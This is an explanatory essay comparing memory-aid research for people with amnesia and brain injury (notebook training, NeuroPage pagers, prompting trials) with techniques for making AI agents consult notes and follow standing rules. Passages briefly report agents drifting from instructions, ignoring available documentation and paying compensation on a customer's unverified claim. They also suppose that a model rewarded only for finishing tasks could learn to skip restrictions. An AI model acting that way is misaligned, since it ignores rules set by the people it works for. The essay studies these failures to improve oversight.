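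About ten years later, Jamieson, Cullen and colleagues (2015), in *Technological Memory Aid Use by People with Acquired Brain Injury*, repeated the checklist by post in Scotland. Ten of the 18 aids and strategies they could compare had become more common. The share of people using a mobile phone to help their memory rose from 3.2% in the earlier sample to 38% in the new one. Paper aids were still much more common, with 79% using calendars and 77% using diaries. Another common strategy was asking someone for a reminder, which 78% did. People who were younger, had used more aids before their injury and rated their own memory as poorer used more aids of all kinds.

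These figures probably overstate how many people with serious memory loss use aids. Of the 308 people who received the survey, 81 returned a complete one, and people with serious memory loss find it hard to remember to fill in and post a form. A third of those who replied rated their memory within the normal range for the general population.

The finding about age may not hold everywhere either. In *Demographic Characteristics, Motivation and Perception of Change as Determinants of Memory Compensation*, older people reported using more external aids, whether or not they had a brain injury. People with brain injuries were no more likely than those without to take notes with pen and paper, so needing a memory aid does not seem enough to make someone use one.

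Habits from before the injury predicted use in both surveys that Evans and Jamieson worked on. The nearest equivalent for an agent is whatever it learned in training. This is only an inference, but it suggests that developers should want a model to have the habit of checking its notes by the time it is deployed.

### Three stages of notebook training

In 1989 the clinicians Sohlberg and Mateer published a method for teaching people with severe memory impairment to use a memory book. The method's three stages are acquisition, application and adaptation. Later programmes have borrowed heavily from it, and Bergquist teaches a version taken from Sohlberg and Mateer's 2001 book.

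In the acquisition stage, the patient learns the name and purpose of each section of the notebook. The clinician asks questions such as "In what section of your Memory Notebook do you record future appointments?" and repeats them until the patient answers easily. With a severely impaired patient, the clinician states the answer first and immediately asks the patient to repeat it, so the patient has no chance to guess wrong. The clinician can then use spaced retrieval, asking the same question after 15 seconds, then 30 seconds, then at increasingly long intervals. If the patient makes a mistake, the clinician shortens the interval.

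In the application stage, the patient uses the notebook for structured tasks while the clinician is there to help. Kime and colleagues had their patient carry messages from one therapist to another, so she had to write each one down and look it up later. They also wrote out the steps of almost every longer task in her day and tested the instructions to make sure she could follow them alone.

During this stage the clinician gradually withdraws help, and Bergquist describes four levels. At the first, someone tells the patient exactly what to do, and at the second they give only a general hint. At the third, the patient learns to cue himself by thinking about where the information would be, and at the fourth he consults the calendar routinely. Clinicians can withdraw the cues quickly if the impairment is mild, but they have to do it slowly if it is severe.

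During adaptation, the patient learns to use the notebook outside the clinic. They might have to tell a relative one thing that happened in therapy that day, or report back about their weekend. Families matter a great deal here. Bergquist describes KH, a 54-year-old project manager with profound memory impairment after a ruptured aneurysm, who used to arrive at therapy thinking it was a work meeting. His wife texted him about his activities and always used a planner herself so that he could see her doing it. He didn't return to his old job, but he now works part time in a supported post, looks after the household and still uses his planner regularly.

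### Why the training relies on habit

Notebook training relies on procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which amnesia often spares. With enough repetition, an alarm or the end of breakfast can prompt a patient to open the notebook, even if the patient doesn't remember the lessons. Bergquist's course teaches longer sequences through chaining, in which the patient practises each step until finishing it becomes the cue for the next.

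Kime and colleagues' patient, who learned to compensate for her poor memory although it had not recovered, shows the difference between the two kinds of memory. Her scores on standard memory tests hardly changed between admission and discharge. On a test of remembering to carry out tasks, in which she was free to take notes, she scored 40% at first, 80% when retested 40 days later, and 90% at discharge.

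Habits of this kind can fail to carry over to new situations. The head-injured patients who learned computer commands from Glisky and Schacter did not know what to do when the wording changed, and a patient who opens a notebook in the clinic may not think to open it in the kitchen. That is a good reason to have a third stage, and to practise in the places where the patient will need the notebook.

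### What the trials found

The evidence for this training starts with single cases. Gopi and colleagues describe Sohlberg and Mateer's patient, a 19-year-old with severe memory deficits who went through the three stages in six months of intensive training. By the end, the patient was using the book in daily life and at work. This shows that the method can work, but a single case can't establish how often it does.

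Kime and colleagues followed their patient for longer. After 64 days in the programme, she had checked her datebook at every chime for a full week without help, and she was still doing so at follow-ups 4, 7 and 13 months after discharge. She stopped using a monthly calendar, which they had introduced late, after she went home, but began using it again about six months later without help from staff or family. She sent her occupational therapist a birthday card in each of the two years after she left.

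These results are impressive, but they have limits. The chime was still sounding, so she may not have learned to open the book without it. At first the researchers counted a check only if staff or her mother had confirmed it, but after 33 days she began keeping the record herself, so the perfect scores depend largely on her own entries. She also received many kinds of help at once, so it is hard to tell which of them worked. Spontaneous recovery is a less likely explanation, because her injury occurred about 20 months before the programme began.

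*Memory Remediation After Severe Closed Head Injury* (Schmitter-Edgecombe, Fahy and colleagues, 1995) describes an early trial that compared nine weeks of notebook training with supportive therapy in eight people who had suffered severe head injuries more than two years earlier. Straight after treatment, a daily checklist showed fewer everyday memory failures in the notebook group. Six months later that group still had fewer failures, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The benefit may have faded, or the trial may have been too small to detect it. Laboratory memory tests showed no effect at either point, as we'd expect if the training teaches people to use a notebook without improving their memory.

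A similar decline appears in people with mild cognitive impairment, whose memory has become noticeably worse but who don't have dementia. *Behavioral Interventions to Prevent or Delay Dementia* gives results from an earlier study of training with a portable calendar and notebook. People who trained did better than untreated people at everyday tasks that depend on memory, by 1.0 standard deviations when training ended, 0.88 after two months and 0.56 after six. More than half of the benefit remained at six months, but these people had much better memories than someone with amnesia.

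Svoboda and Richards (2009), in *Compensating for anterograde amnesia*, adapted the method to train people with moderate to severe memory impairment to use a smartphone. Ten people with similarly severe impairments later went through a programme of this kind, in which trainers kept errors to a minimum and gradually removed the cues. All ten learned to operate a phone or handheld organiser on their own. Their day-to-day functioning improved, and the gains were still there 12 to 19 months after the programme ended. The study compared the same people during periods with and without the device, so it shows that using the device helped, but not that this way of teaching was better than another.

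These studies of notebook and phone training after brain injury cover only about 20 people in total. Clinicians have disagreed about whether such training is worthwhile. Kime and colleagues quote two critics who considered it time-consuming and its benefits minimal, and a review that concluded patients rarely kept their gains. But they also cite Wilson's finding that patients were using more aids 5 to 10 years after their injuries than before. Wilson suspected that people saw how the aids were useful only once they were back home and facing everyday problems.

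### Prompts that build a habit

The 2022 trial by Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues directly tested whether prompting makes the habit last. The participants all had mild cognitive impairment with memory loss, knew they had a problem and wanted help with it. They took a four-week course, modelled on Sohlberg and Mateer's, in using EMMA, a tablet app with a calendar, to-do list and notes. Everyone received hourly alarms for a few days near the start. After that, one group had to rely on sticky notes, relatives or their own routines.

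The other group lived with motion and door sensors that could recognise activities such as cooking and washing. If someone hadn't used the app for an hour, the system waited until they moved from one activity to another, then asked whether now was a good time to use it. If no such moment came within 30 minutes, it asked anyway. The researchers had planned to prompt at every change of activity, but added the hour's wait after one of the first participants got too many prompts. People received three or four prompts a day.

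Three months after training, 93% of the prompted group were still using the app regularly, compared with 27% of the others. The prompted group opened it an average of 3.9 times a day, and the others 0.8 times. The researchers had turned the prompts off during the second month, expecting use to fall, but it didn't. By then people seemed to be opening the app out of habit.

This is the best evidence here that temporary prompts can lead to lasting use, but it comes from only 29 people. Because of an equipment delay, the researchers assigned the first ten participants in two blocks and randomised only the rest. Some prompts also continued into the month when they should have been off. The three people who dropped out during training had all recalled nothing from a word list after a delay, although two others with the same score finished. People with true amnesia might do worse, and might need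 the prompts permanently.

The extra use of the app also had little effect on how people rated their daily functioning or quality of life. These ratings may understate the benefit, since people don't always judge their own functioning accurately. But someone who opens their notes four times a day can still miss the entry they need.

### Telling an agent to read its notes

An agent with fixed weights can't build a habit through practice on the job. Its developers can instead tell it to read its notes, have the harness load them, or train the model before deployment to consult them.

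Anthropic's memory tool, released in September 2025, takes the first approach. It gives Claude a directory of files to read and edit. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic adds an instruction to the system prompt that includes "ALWAYS VIEW YOUR MEMORY DIRECTORY BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE." The instruction also tells Claude to record its progress, because its context might be reset at any moment.

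The wording ties reading the notes to the start of the task, which the model is unlikely to miss. This is much like a person tying a notebook check to breakfast, though nobody seems to have tested whether it works for the same reason. The instruction doesn't help much with a note that becomes relevant hours later. By then the model may have forgotten what it read, or compaction may have removed it, and the instruction doesn't specify when to look again.

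An instruction can make a large difference, as the web-hosting company Vercel found in a test it published in January 2026, *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*. Its coding agents had to use features of a web framework that were too new to be in the models' training data. Vercel put the documentation in a "skill", a folder that an agent can open when it decides the contents are relevant. The agents never opened it in 56% of cases, and they passed 53% of the tests, the same share as with no documentation.

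When Vercel added an explicit instruction to use the skill, the agents opened it more than 95% of the time and passed 79% of the tests. Small changes in the instruction had large effects. Agents did better when told to explore the project first and then open the documentation than when simply told they must open it. Documentation differs from an agent's own notes, so the 56% figure is only a rough guide to how often agents neglect their memory. Still, like the patient with the unopened datebook, the agents often did not consult information they had available.

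Getting a model to write notes may be harder than getting it to read them, since Saha's agent saved hardly any despite repeated instructions. A model gains nothing from reading an empty directory, so a developer whose agent seems to ignore its memory should first check whether the memory contained anything.

### Loading the notes automatically

Vercel then put an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. The index was about 8 kilobytes and listed where to find each topic. With it, the agents passed every test. They could already see what documentation there was, so they no longer had to decide whether to look for it, but they still had to open the right page.

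Loading only an index is probably the most useful arrangement for a large store of notes. The full notes would fill the context window, while an index takes up little space and lists what the model could look up. With nothing loaded, the model would have to guess whether a relevant note exists. The index resembles the orientation page in a patient's memory book, though no one seems to have compared the two.

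The wording of an index entry affects whether the model opens the file. An entry such as "rules about deleting email" gives the model a reason to open the file before deleting an email, whereas "user preferences" does not. If the rule is only a sentence long, the harness might as well load the whole sentence, which removes a step at which the agent could fail.

Loading the notes also makes the agent easier to oversee. A harness can log which notes it placed in the context and when, so an investigator can tell whether the agent had seen a rule before breaking it. If the agent is instead told to open the file, the log shows whether it did, but a reader of the log learns of a failure only after it has happened. The harness can also open the notes at fixed points, such as after every compaction or before each new subtask. The model then has to read them and find the entry that applies, as Kime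 and colleagues' patient did after the chime.

Loading standing rules into the agent's context is the safer default. Developers should reserve instructions to consult the notes for material that is too large to load, and should measure how often their agents follow those instructions.

### Training the model to use its memory

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens the choices that led to a good result. In *Memory-R1* (2025), Yan, Yang and colleagues trained one model to manage a memory store by adding, updating or deleting entries, or leaving them alone, and a second to answer questions using those entries. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right, so nobody had to label each memory operation as good or bad. The system outperformed earlier memory systems after training on only 152 question-answer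 pairs.

In *Memory-R1*, however, the software searches the store automatically for each question. The training improves what the models write and how they use the search results, but it doesn't teach them to consult the store. MemAgent, which *AMBER* tested on web tasks, has a similar limit. It is designed to read long documents one segment at a time, and it learns through reinforcement learning to overwrite a fixed-length memory as it goes. That memory is always in context, so MemAgent never has to decide whether to consult it.

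*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to teaching the habit itself. It turns storing, retrieving, updating and deleting into tools the model can call whenever it chooses. Training has three stages. First, the model sees information it can save. Next, the researchers clear its immediate context, leave its long-term store intact, and give it distracting material. Finally, they set a task that depends on the saved information, and the result also determines the reward for the earlier memory steps. A model that saved the right fact and later retrieved it therefore gets credit for both.

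The stages look a little like Sohlberg and Mateer's, since each programme starts with simple practice and ends with a realistic task. But the model has to learn a habit that will transfer to stores it has never seen, whereas the patient practises with the notebook she will carry for years. A developer would mainly need to test whether the model's habit transfers.

Both systems learned from tasks in which using memory led to a better answer or a finished job. But an agent that checks a standing rule may find that it has to stop, so a model rewarded only for finishing could learn to look up helpful facts and skip the restrictions. Developers who want an agent to consult its rules need training tasks in which the agent should ask first or do nothing, which neither paper tests.

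### Putting the notes into the weights

*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes having the model learn what is in its notes so that it can do without them. The paper compares today's agents, with their ever-longer prompts, to a person with anterograde amnesia who depends on a system of notes.

Their method works in rounds. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and people review its mistakes and write hints that would have prevented them. The agent then tries again with the hints in its context and does better. Next comes a step called context distillation, which trains the model to act without the hints as it did with them. In outline, the training minimises

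D( π₀(a | x, h) ‖ π(a | x) )

where x is the task so far, h is the set of hints, a is the agent's next output, π₀ is the model that can see the hints, π is the model in training, which can't, and D measures how far apart their predictions are. When D is small, the hints have become unnecessary. The researchers can remove them, collect new mistakes and begin another round.

After a few rounds, an agent built on Meta's open model Llama 3 outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on tasks that required looking up information and using tools in the right order. All of these models are far behind the best of December 2026, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model. It also avoids the paradox of the notebook, because a model that has absorbed a hint doesn't have to remember to look it up.

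This suits knowledge that stays the same and applies to many tasks, such as how a company's database is organised. It works much less well for other records. A promise made to a customer this morning needs to take effect today, before anyone could retrain the model. A user can delete a rule from a file in seconds, but there is no simple way to remove a single rule from a model's weights. Overseers also can't read the weights to see which rules are in force, so they would have to infer them from the agent's behaviour. Developers should therefore keep a written copy of a rule even if the agent follows it from habit.

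## Reminders that arrive without being asked for

Even a patient with a good notebook habit has to start each check himself. A pager or phone alert reaches him even if he has forgotten there is anything to look up. Hou (2016), in *Coping with Prospective Memory Failures*, divides a delayed task into four stages: forming the intention, remembering it, starting at the right moment, and carrying it out. People with prospective memory problems mostly fail at the third stage, because they are busy with something else when the moment comes. A timed message interrupts them, and if it names the task, they don't have to recall what it was.

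Somebody still has to set the reminder, and the user has to notice it and know what it is for. The case report *Implementing neuropsychological rehabilitation following severe traumatic brain injury* describes a man, FS, whose clinicians set alerts on his iPad. The default sounds didn't work well enough, so the clinicians switched to an app with louder ones. In *Remindful* (2026), a study of reminders for people with dementia, one man's caregiver wasn't sure whether he thought the spoken prompts came from the television. The man realised they were for him once they included his name.

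### The NeuroPage trials

Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (2001), in *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system*, tested NeuroPage, the service that sends reminders to a pager, with 143 people aged 8 to 83, an unusually large trial for this field. The participants had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation, and most had had a head injury or a stroke. After a two-week baseline without pagers, one group received pagers immediately while the other waited seven weeks. The first group then returned their pagers, and the second group received theirs.

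More than 80% of those who completed the 16-week trial were significantly better at everyday tasks, such as taking medicine and keeping appointments, with the pager than at baseline.

In a simple before-and-after study, this improvement could have had other causes. Some people recover over time, and taking part in a study may make them pay more attention to their tasks. Both effects should help people waiting for a pager as much as people using one, so the waiting group shows how much improvement to expect without it. Because everyone eventually gets a pager, researchers can also compare each person's results with and without it, so it matters less if one group is younger or less impaired. However, people knew whether they had a pager, so the design can't rule out that expecting to improve helped them. The 80% figure also excludes people who dropped out.

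Seven weeks after returning the pager, most of the people who improved were still doing significantly better than at baseline. Perhaps the prompts had turned some tasks into routines, as the app prompts seem to have done in the trial by Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues. That could happen with a pill taken every morning, but hardly with a one-off dental appointment. Recovery may also have contributed. Nobody was still waiting for a pager by then, so there was no comparison group to rule it out.

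Jamieson saw less lasting benefit when four people with brain injuries tried a smartwatch that delivered reminders from their phones. Three used it successfully throughout and two remembered more while wearing it, but all four did much worse when he took it away. Clinicians therefore shouldn't assume a patient can give up an aid after using it successfully for a few weeks.

*Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia* points out that few people in the NeuroPage trial had dementia, so its results may not apply to people whose condition is getting worse. *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis* (Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues, 2018) later tested the service in 38 people with the disease, which often affects memory. Participants received NeuroPage reminders on their mobile phones for one period and texts with news headlines or sports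 updates for another. The news and sports texts were a useful control for any benefit of simply receiving regular messages.

People scored almost the same on a questionnaire about everyday memory whether they used NeuroPage or received the news texts (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations). But they forgot only 9% of the items in their daily diaries with NeuroPage, compared with 31% with the news texts, and they reported less distress with NeuroPage.

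Both results can be right. The questionnaire covers everyday memory failures, such as losing things or repeating a story, which a reminder about a hospital appointment doesn't prevent. The diary recorded particular things people had to do, and a reminder should help with those. An aid can therefore work well for the tasks someone has entered without reducing other memory failures.

### Calendars and televisions

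Electronic calendars combine a record with a reminder. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* (Zemsky and Gillen, 2025) describes a 2011 trial by McDonald and colleagues in which people with brain injuries completed 82% of their target tasks with Google Calendar and 55% with a standard diary. Both aids can store the same appointment, but only the calendar alerts the user when it is due, so we'd expect the alert to account for roughly the whole 27-point difference.

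Soda, Bartucca and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic review and meta-analysis on prospective memory rehabilitation in adults*, rated the trial at high risk of bias in how it selected people, treated them, measured the results and reported them.

The same review describes a trial of television prompting by Lemoncello and colleagues, also from 2011. Their system showed reminders with sound and pictures on the patient's own television at scheduled times. People completed 72% of their daily tasks with the prompts and 43% without. The patient doesn't have to carry a television or learn to use it, but it can't remind someone who is out.

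Prompting doesn't always improve people's lives overall. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia* mentions another prompting device that had no effect on quality of life, possibly because it kept breaking down during the study.

### Content-free cueing

The reminders so far all name a task. In content-free cueing, the message is only a prompt to stop and think about what one had planned to do. Fish and colleagues tested this in 2007 with people who had brain injuries. They trained each person to respond to the word "STOP" by pausing and going over their intentions, and asked them to phone an answering service at set times each day. On randomly chosen days, they also texted them the cue. The texts didn't mention the calls or arrive when the calls were due, but people did better at making the calls on the days they received the texts.

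The result suggests that people sometimes know what they have to do but don't think of it while doing something else. Zemsky and Gillen also list general reminders throughout the day among the strategies that help people engage with their tasks.

A content-free cue can't supply a fact that someone has lost. A person with severe amnesia may stop, think and remember nothing, unless the cue leads to a notebook. Kime and colleagues' hourly chime did this by prompting their patient to open her datebook. Because nobody has to predict which tasks will come up, a content-free cue can also help with event-based tasks, which can't be scheduled in advance.

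### The pooled evidence

Soda and colleagues combined ten randomised trials with 477 participants to estimate how much rehabilitation helps prospective memory. They measured the benefit with Hedges' g, which is the difference between the treated and control groups in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average results or average improvements in the two groups, SD is the spread of individual scores, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. The pooled result was g = 0.55. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person did better than about 71% of the control group.

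The 95% confidence interval for the average effect across the ten trials runs from 0.29 to 0.80. Since the interval lies well above zero, the average benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

A clinic starting a new programme needs to know how well that programme might work, which can differ from the average. The prediction interval answers this question, and it runs from −0.15 to 1.26. The standard formula is

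average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the uncertainty in the average, τ is how much the true effect varies from one programme to another, and t is a multiplier of about 2.3 for ten trials. More trials would reduce SE, but they wouldn't make the programmes themselves any more alike. The interval includes zero, so a new programme might do nothing, or it might help a great deal.

The average is probably too high. Small trials tended to report larger effects, which often happens when trials with disappointing results go unpublished. Soda and colleagues corrected for this with trim and fill, a method that estimates what the missing trials would have found and adds them to the pool. Adding three trials lowered g to 0.35, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.64. The correction is rough, but 0.35 is the safer figure to plan with.

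Neither figure measures how well reminders work, because the pool mixes television prompting and handheld computers with group therapy, computerised memory exercises and training in a virtual-reality shop. The virtual-reality training contributed most to the pooled effect. Both NeuroPage trials fall outside the review, one because it is too old and the other because it studied a progressive disease. The Google Calendar trial isn't in the pool either. There were too few trials for the researchers to compare types of treatment.

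Few of the participants are likely to have had pure amnesia. Across the 27 studies in the wider review, 59% of the 1,405 participants had a traumatic brain injury and 29% had had a stroke. Only ten had had a lack of oxygen to the brain, encephalitis or a similar illness, which are classic causes of amnesia. Head injuries can also cause severe amnesia, but they often damage attention and planning too.

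The best evidence for reminders therefore comes from the individual trials, which are fairly consistent. People complete more of the tasks they are reminded about, but reminders have little or no effect on their memory in general.

### Repeating the rules to an agent

Reminding an agent of a rule can be useful even when pinning already keeps the rule in its context, because models follow early instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that models drift from their instructions in as few as eight rounds of conversation.

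The simplest remedy is to repeat the rules on a schedule. *ReCAP* (2025), a system for planning long tasks, inserts the full rules again every ten calls to the model to prevent "rule amnesia". *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a conversation in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, exceeded its word limit on the second and third turns, then stayed within the limit again when the researchers restated the rules on the fourth. This is a single conversation, so it shows only that a reminder can work.

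*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with over 8,000 prompts. It borrows the idea of prospective memory from psychology and tests whether a model still follows a formatting rule, such as ending with a particular phrase, while it solves other problems. The models were o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, all well behind today's best.

The models obeyed the rule about 67% to 88% of the time when it was embedded in an ordinary request. They obeyed it 90% to 100% of the time when Mittal highlighted the rule at the top and added a sentence at the end telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions.

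The improvement can't be credited to the closing reminder alone, because Mittal also changed how the prompt presented the rule. The original requests included a writing task, such as an essay in capital letters, which the new version left out. The model therefore had a clearer rule and less to do.

In a second experiment, Mittal measured the effect of the closing reminder more directly by giving the models up to five rules at once and comparing matched prompts with and without it. The reminder raised the share of answers that obeyed every rule by an average of 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The results for o4-mini ranged from a 25-point gain to a 20-point loss, depending on the number of rules and the amount of other work. Some of that variation is noise, because each condition had only ten prompts. Mittal concludes that developers shouldn't rely on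 one general reminder for several rules, and suggests trying a separate reminder for each.

*Omni-Life* (2026) also found that specific reminders work better than general ones. It tests assistants that watch and listen continuously and have to speak up at the right moments. Regular reminders helped four of the five models, and the best interval varied by model. With reminders that repeated the whole task, every model caught more of the moments when it should speak than it did with general reminders, although the Qwen model caught only one more.

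Among tests on models, this one comes closest to comparing a NeuroPage message with a content-free cue. It doesn't prove that the models had forgotten anything, because each reminder was also a new message, and receiving any new message may have been enough to trigger a response. Still, a harness can repeat a rule as easily as it can send a general reminder, so there is little reason to leave the rule out.

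*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that an explicit safety warning reduced unsafe actions for most models, but it helped less with some kinds of risk than with others. The Claude models had little room to improve because they rarely took unsafe actions even without the warning.

### To-do lists and scheduled prompts

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory in agents more directly. It adapts Virtual Week, a board-game test that psychologists use to study the effects of ageing and illness. The agent lives through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it chooses an everyday action, such as pouring coffee or making toast, and decides whether any outstanding task is due. Some tasks depend on the time and others on an event, and the agent can see some events only by checking its email or another source. The list of actions also includes decoys.

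Agents get a score called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tasks done at the right step, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of missed tasks. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and one that tries everything at every step scores badly because of its false alarms.

Liu and Gabriel ran eight models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, with several kinds of support. In one version, the agent kept a to-do list in its context and updated it at every step. Other versions used a "heartbeat", a regular reminder to consider checking its sources. Either the agent could choose to turn the heartbeat on, or the harness imposed it every 60 or 30 simulated minutes. The scores below are averages for the eight models, and the false alarms are totals.

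| Support | F1 | False alarms | Tasks carried over from an earlier day | Tasks whose details changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Automatic, every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% | 44.4% |
| Automatic, every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |

The half-hourly heartbeat helped agents notice things. They completed 15.8% of the tasks that depended on a hidden source other than the clock, compared with 10.0% when the heartbeat was optional. But they also acted far more often when nothing was due, and the harm from this outweighed the gain.

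The optional heartbeat has the best average, mostly because of one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Across the other seven models, it adds about 1.5 points on average, while the to-do list adds about 2.4. GPT-5.3-Codex did best with no support. Since each result comes from a single run, the only firm conclusion is that frequent automatic nudges cause many false alarms.

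A heartbeat resembles a content-free cue, since it prompts the agent to look around without naming a task. Nobody has compared the two directly, and the results so far differ. Fish and colleagues' messages helped people make their calls, while the automatic heartbeats lowered agents' overall scores. This may be because Fish and colleagues had trained people in what to do when the message came.

When a task depends on the time, such as sending a report on Friday, it makes little sense to nudge the agent to check the clock. The harness has its own clock, so it can hold the task and deliver a reminder that names the task when it is due, as NeuroPage does. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its agents store each intention as a structured record, ordinary code tracks which are still pending, and the model does only the parts that require understanding language.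 This design set a new record on PM-Bench and let small models beat the best published result for a large one.

### Reminders written by a second model

A harness can also use a second model to decide when the first one needs reminding. Wu, Zhang and colleagues built one such model at Meta, a "memory agent" that watches another agent work (*Remember When It Matters*, 2026). After each step, the memory agent updates its notes on the task's requirements, discovered facts and failed attempts. It then either writes a short reminder for the other agent's next step or adds nothing.

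In one test, an agent handled customer service for an airline. A customer claimed to have Gold status, but the agent's own look-up showed an ordinary member. Without the memory agent, the service agent paid compensation based on the customer's claim. When the memory agent was running, the service agent received a reminder to rely on the verified record.

Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. On customer-service tasks, the success rate rose from 55.0% to 61.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.2% to 68.7% for Opus 4.6 itself. On command-line tasks, the gains were 8.3 points for Sonnet and 2.4 for Opus. Stronger models may benefit less, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

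The researchers also tried removing parts of the system, using Sonnet on the 278 customer-service tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No memory agent | 55.0% |
| All notes shown at every step | 58.6% |
| Reminders without any stored notes | 60.8% |
| Reminders only when needed | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |

Selective reminders and reminders at every step produced nearly the same results over all the tasks, with a difference of about one task in 278. Wu and colleagues conclude that selective reminders work best because they have the highest average when each of the three types of business counts equally, but that is a weak basis for the claim.

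Most of the gain remained even when the second model was given only the recent steps and no stored notes. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a stronger model review Sonnet's work. Stored notes seemed to matter more on the airline tasks, where the success rate was 62% without them and 78% with the full system, but there were only 50 of those tasks.

Showing the agent all the notes helped less than showing it a reminder written from them, perhaps because with all the notes it still had to pick out the one that applied.

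### Reminders fired by an event

A harness can watch for the event that triggers a standing rule, since a timer doesn't suit this kind of reminder. If the agent is about to run a delete command, the harness can hold the command and insert "The user said to ask before deleting anything." Detecting the event is easy when it is a named command. For other events, something has to judge whether the note applies, which is harder.

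*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent called OPENDEV that uses such reminders. Its developers noticed that an agent told to run the tests after every edit would do so for the first few turns and then stop. Repeating all the instructions every few turns would have wasted space, so OPENDEV inserts one short reminder just before the point where the agent tends to go wrong.

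The developers found that the model followed these reminders noticeably more often when sent as user messages than as system messages, though they give no figures. But the harness's words then appear in the log as the user's. A harness that does this should label its reminders so that an investigator can tell what the user said.

Some rules can't be matched to the user's request because they depend on information the agent hasn't looked up yet. A rule requiring approval for refunds above $500, for example, becomes relevant only once the agent knows the amount. *Decision Context* (2026) recommends searching the rules again as new information comes in, and adding any that now apply before the next tool call. It also reports that agents follow direct instructions more consistently than descriptions of past corrections. "Get approval for refunds above $500" should therefore work better than "The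 user was unhappy about a large refund in March."

A reminder's wording can make things worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models were more likely to repeat a failed command when the harness quoted it back, and telling them not to repeat it made almost no difference.

Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, measured how often a model acts on a well-timed reminder. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 200 coding tasks. When it made certain mistakes, such as editing code unrelated to the problem, they inserted a reminder at that point. The model corrected or avoided the error only 45.8% of the time. Larger models probably do better, but developers should measure the rate for the model they use before they rely on reminders.

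Training made the model follow reminders much more often. It followed 49.3% of them after training on successful coding sessions, and 77.1% after also training on 2,000 examples of following reminders.

Luo and colleagues then trained the model to do without reminders. When it failed a task, a copy of the model went over the same steps with the reminders, and training moved the original's choices closer to the copy's. Some reminders covered the whole task, while others were visible for only one decision. The trained model received no reminders but made 222 errors, compared with 446 for the untrained model. Its average success rate on three coding benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 47.9%, although part of that gain came from ordinary coding practice.

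This looks a little like what happened with the patients who kept their gains after returning the pager, but that comparison is only an inference. The patients improved while using the pager in daily life, whereas the model improved only because its developers trained it.

For an action that can't be undone, a reminder that works 77% of the time is not enough. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a stricter use of the same kind of trigger. After the agent writes code, the harness scans the code for sensitive tools and pauses until someone approves, unless the operator has made approval automatic. This check doesn't depend on the model recalling or following the rule. A reminder is better suited to rules that apply too often for a person to approve each case, such as running the tests after an edit.

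### Whether frequent reminders come to be ignored

Reminders are easy to overuse because they take little effort to send. People tend to tune out messages they see too often, which psychologists call habituation. Hou treats the number of reminders as a trade-off between reliability and annoyance. Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues faced the same trade-off and reduced their prompts after one participant got too many.

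There is little evidence on how fast this happens with memory aids. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) says that the share of people who click on app notifications typically falls by 15% to 25% over 30 days when the messages follow a fixed template, and that varying the wording slows the decline. But people have more reason to respond to a reminder about their medicine than to a commercial notification, so the figure is a poor guide to how patients respond.

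*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to measure the problem. It studies people who receive advice from software again and again, and splits the effect of the advice on decision t into two parts:

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Here δₜ is the effect the advice would have on someone new to it, Δₜ is the change due to earlier exposure, and τₜ is the total effect. In the model of alert fatigue, people follow the advice less often over time, but it helps just as much when they do. A falling success rate can therefore mean that people have stopped paying attention, even if the alerts are no worse than before.

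A model with fixed weights can't habituate quite as a person does, because reminders don't change its weights. But earlier reminders stay in its context until compaction removes them, and a long run of identical messages might make the next one less effective. OPENDEV's developers suspected something like this and limited how often a reminder can repeat so that it doesn't turn into noise, but they didn't measure the effect.

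The experiments so far don't show models ignoring frequent reminders. Sonnet did as well with a reminder at every step as with selective ones, though the reminders changed with the situation. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) added a one-line safety reminder to 32 harmless situations to test whether it would disrupt normal work. The model, Qwen3-14B, still made a tool call every time, and in 94% of cases it chose the same tool as it had without the reminder. This shows that one extra reminder does little harm, but the experiment didn't test the effect of repeating it many times.

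The clearest problem in the agent experiments is that agents respond too readily to reminders. In PM-Bench, agents that received automatic nudges produced more than twice as many false alarms. Too many alerts may lead an agent to take unnecessary actions, rather than to ignore the alerts as a person might through habituation.

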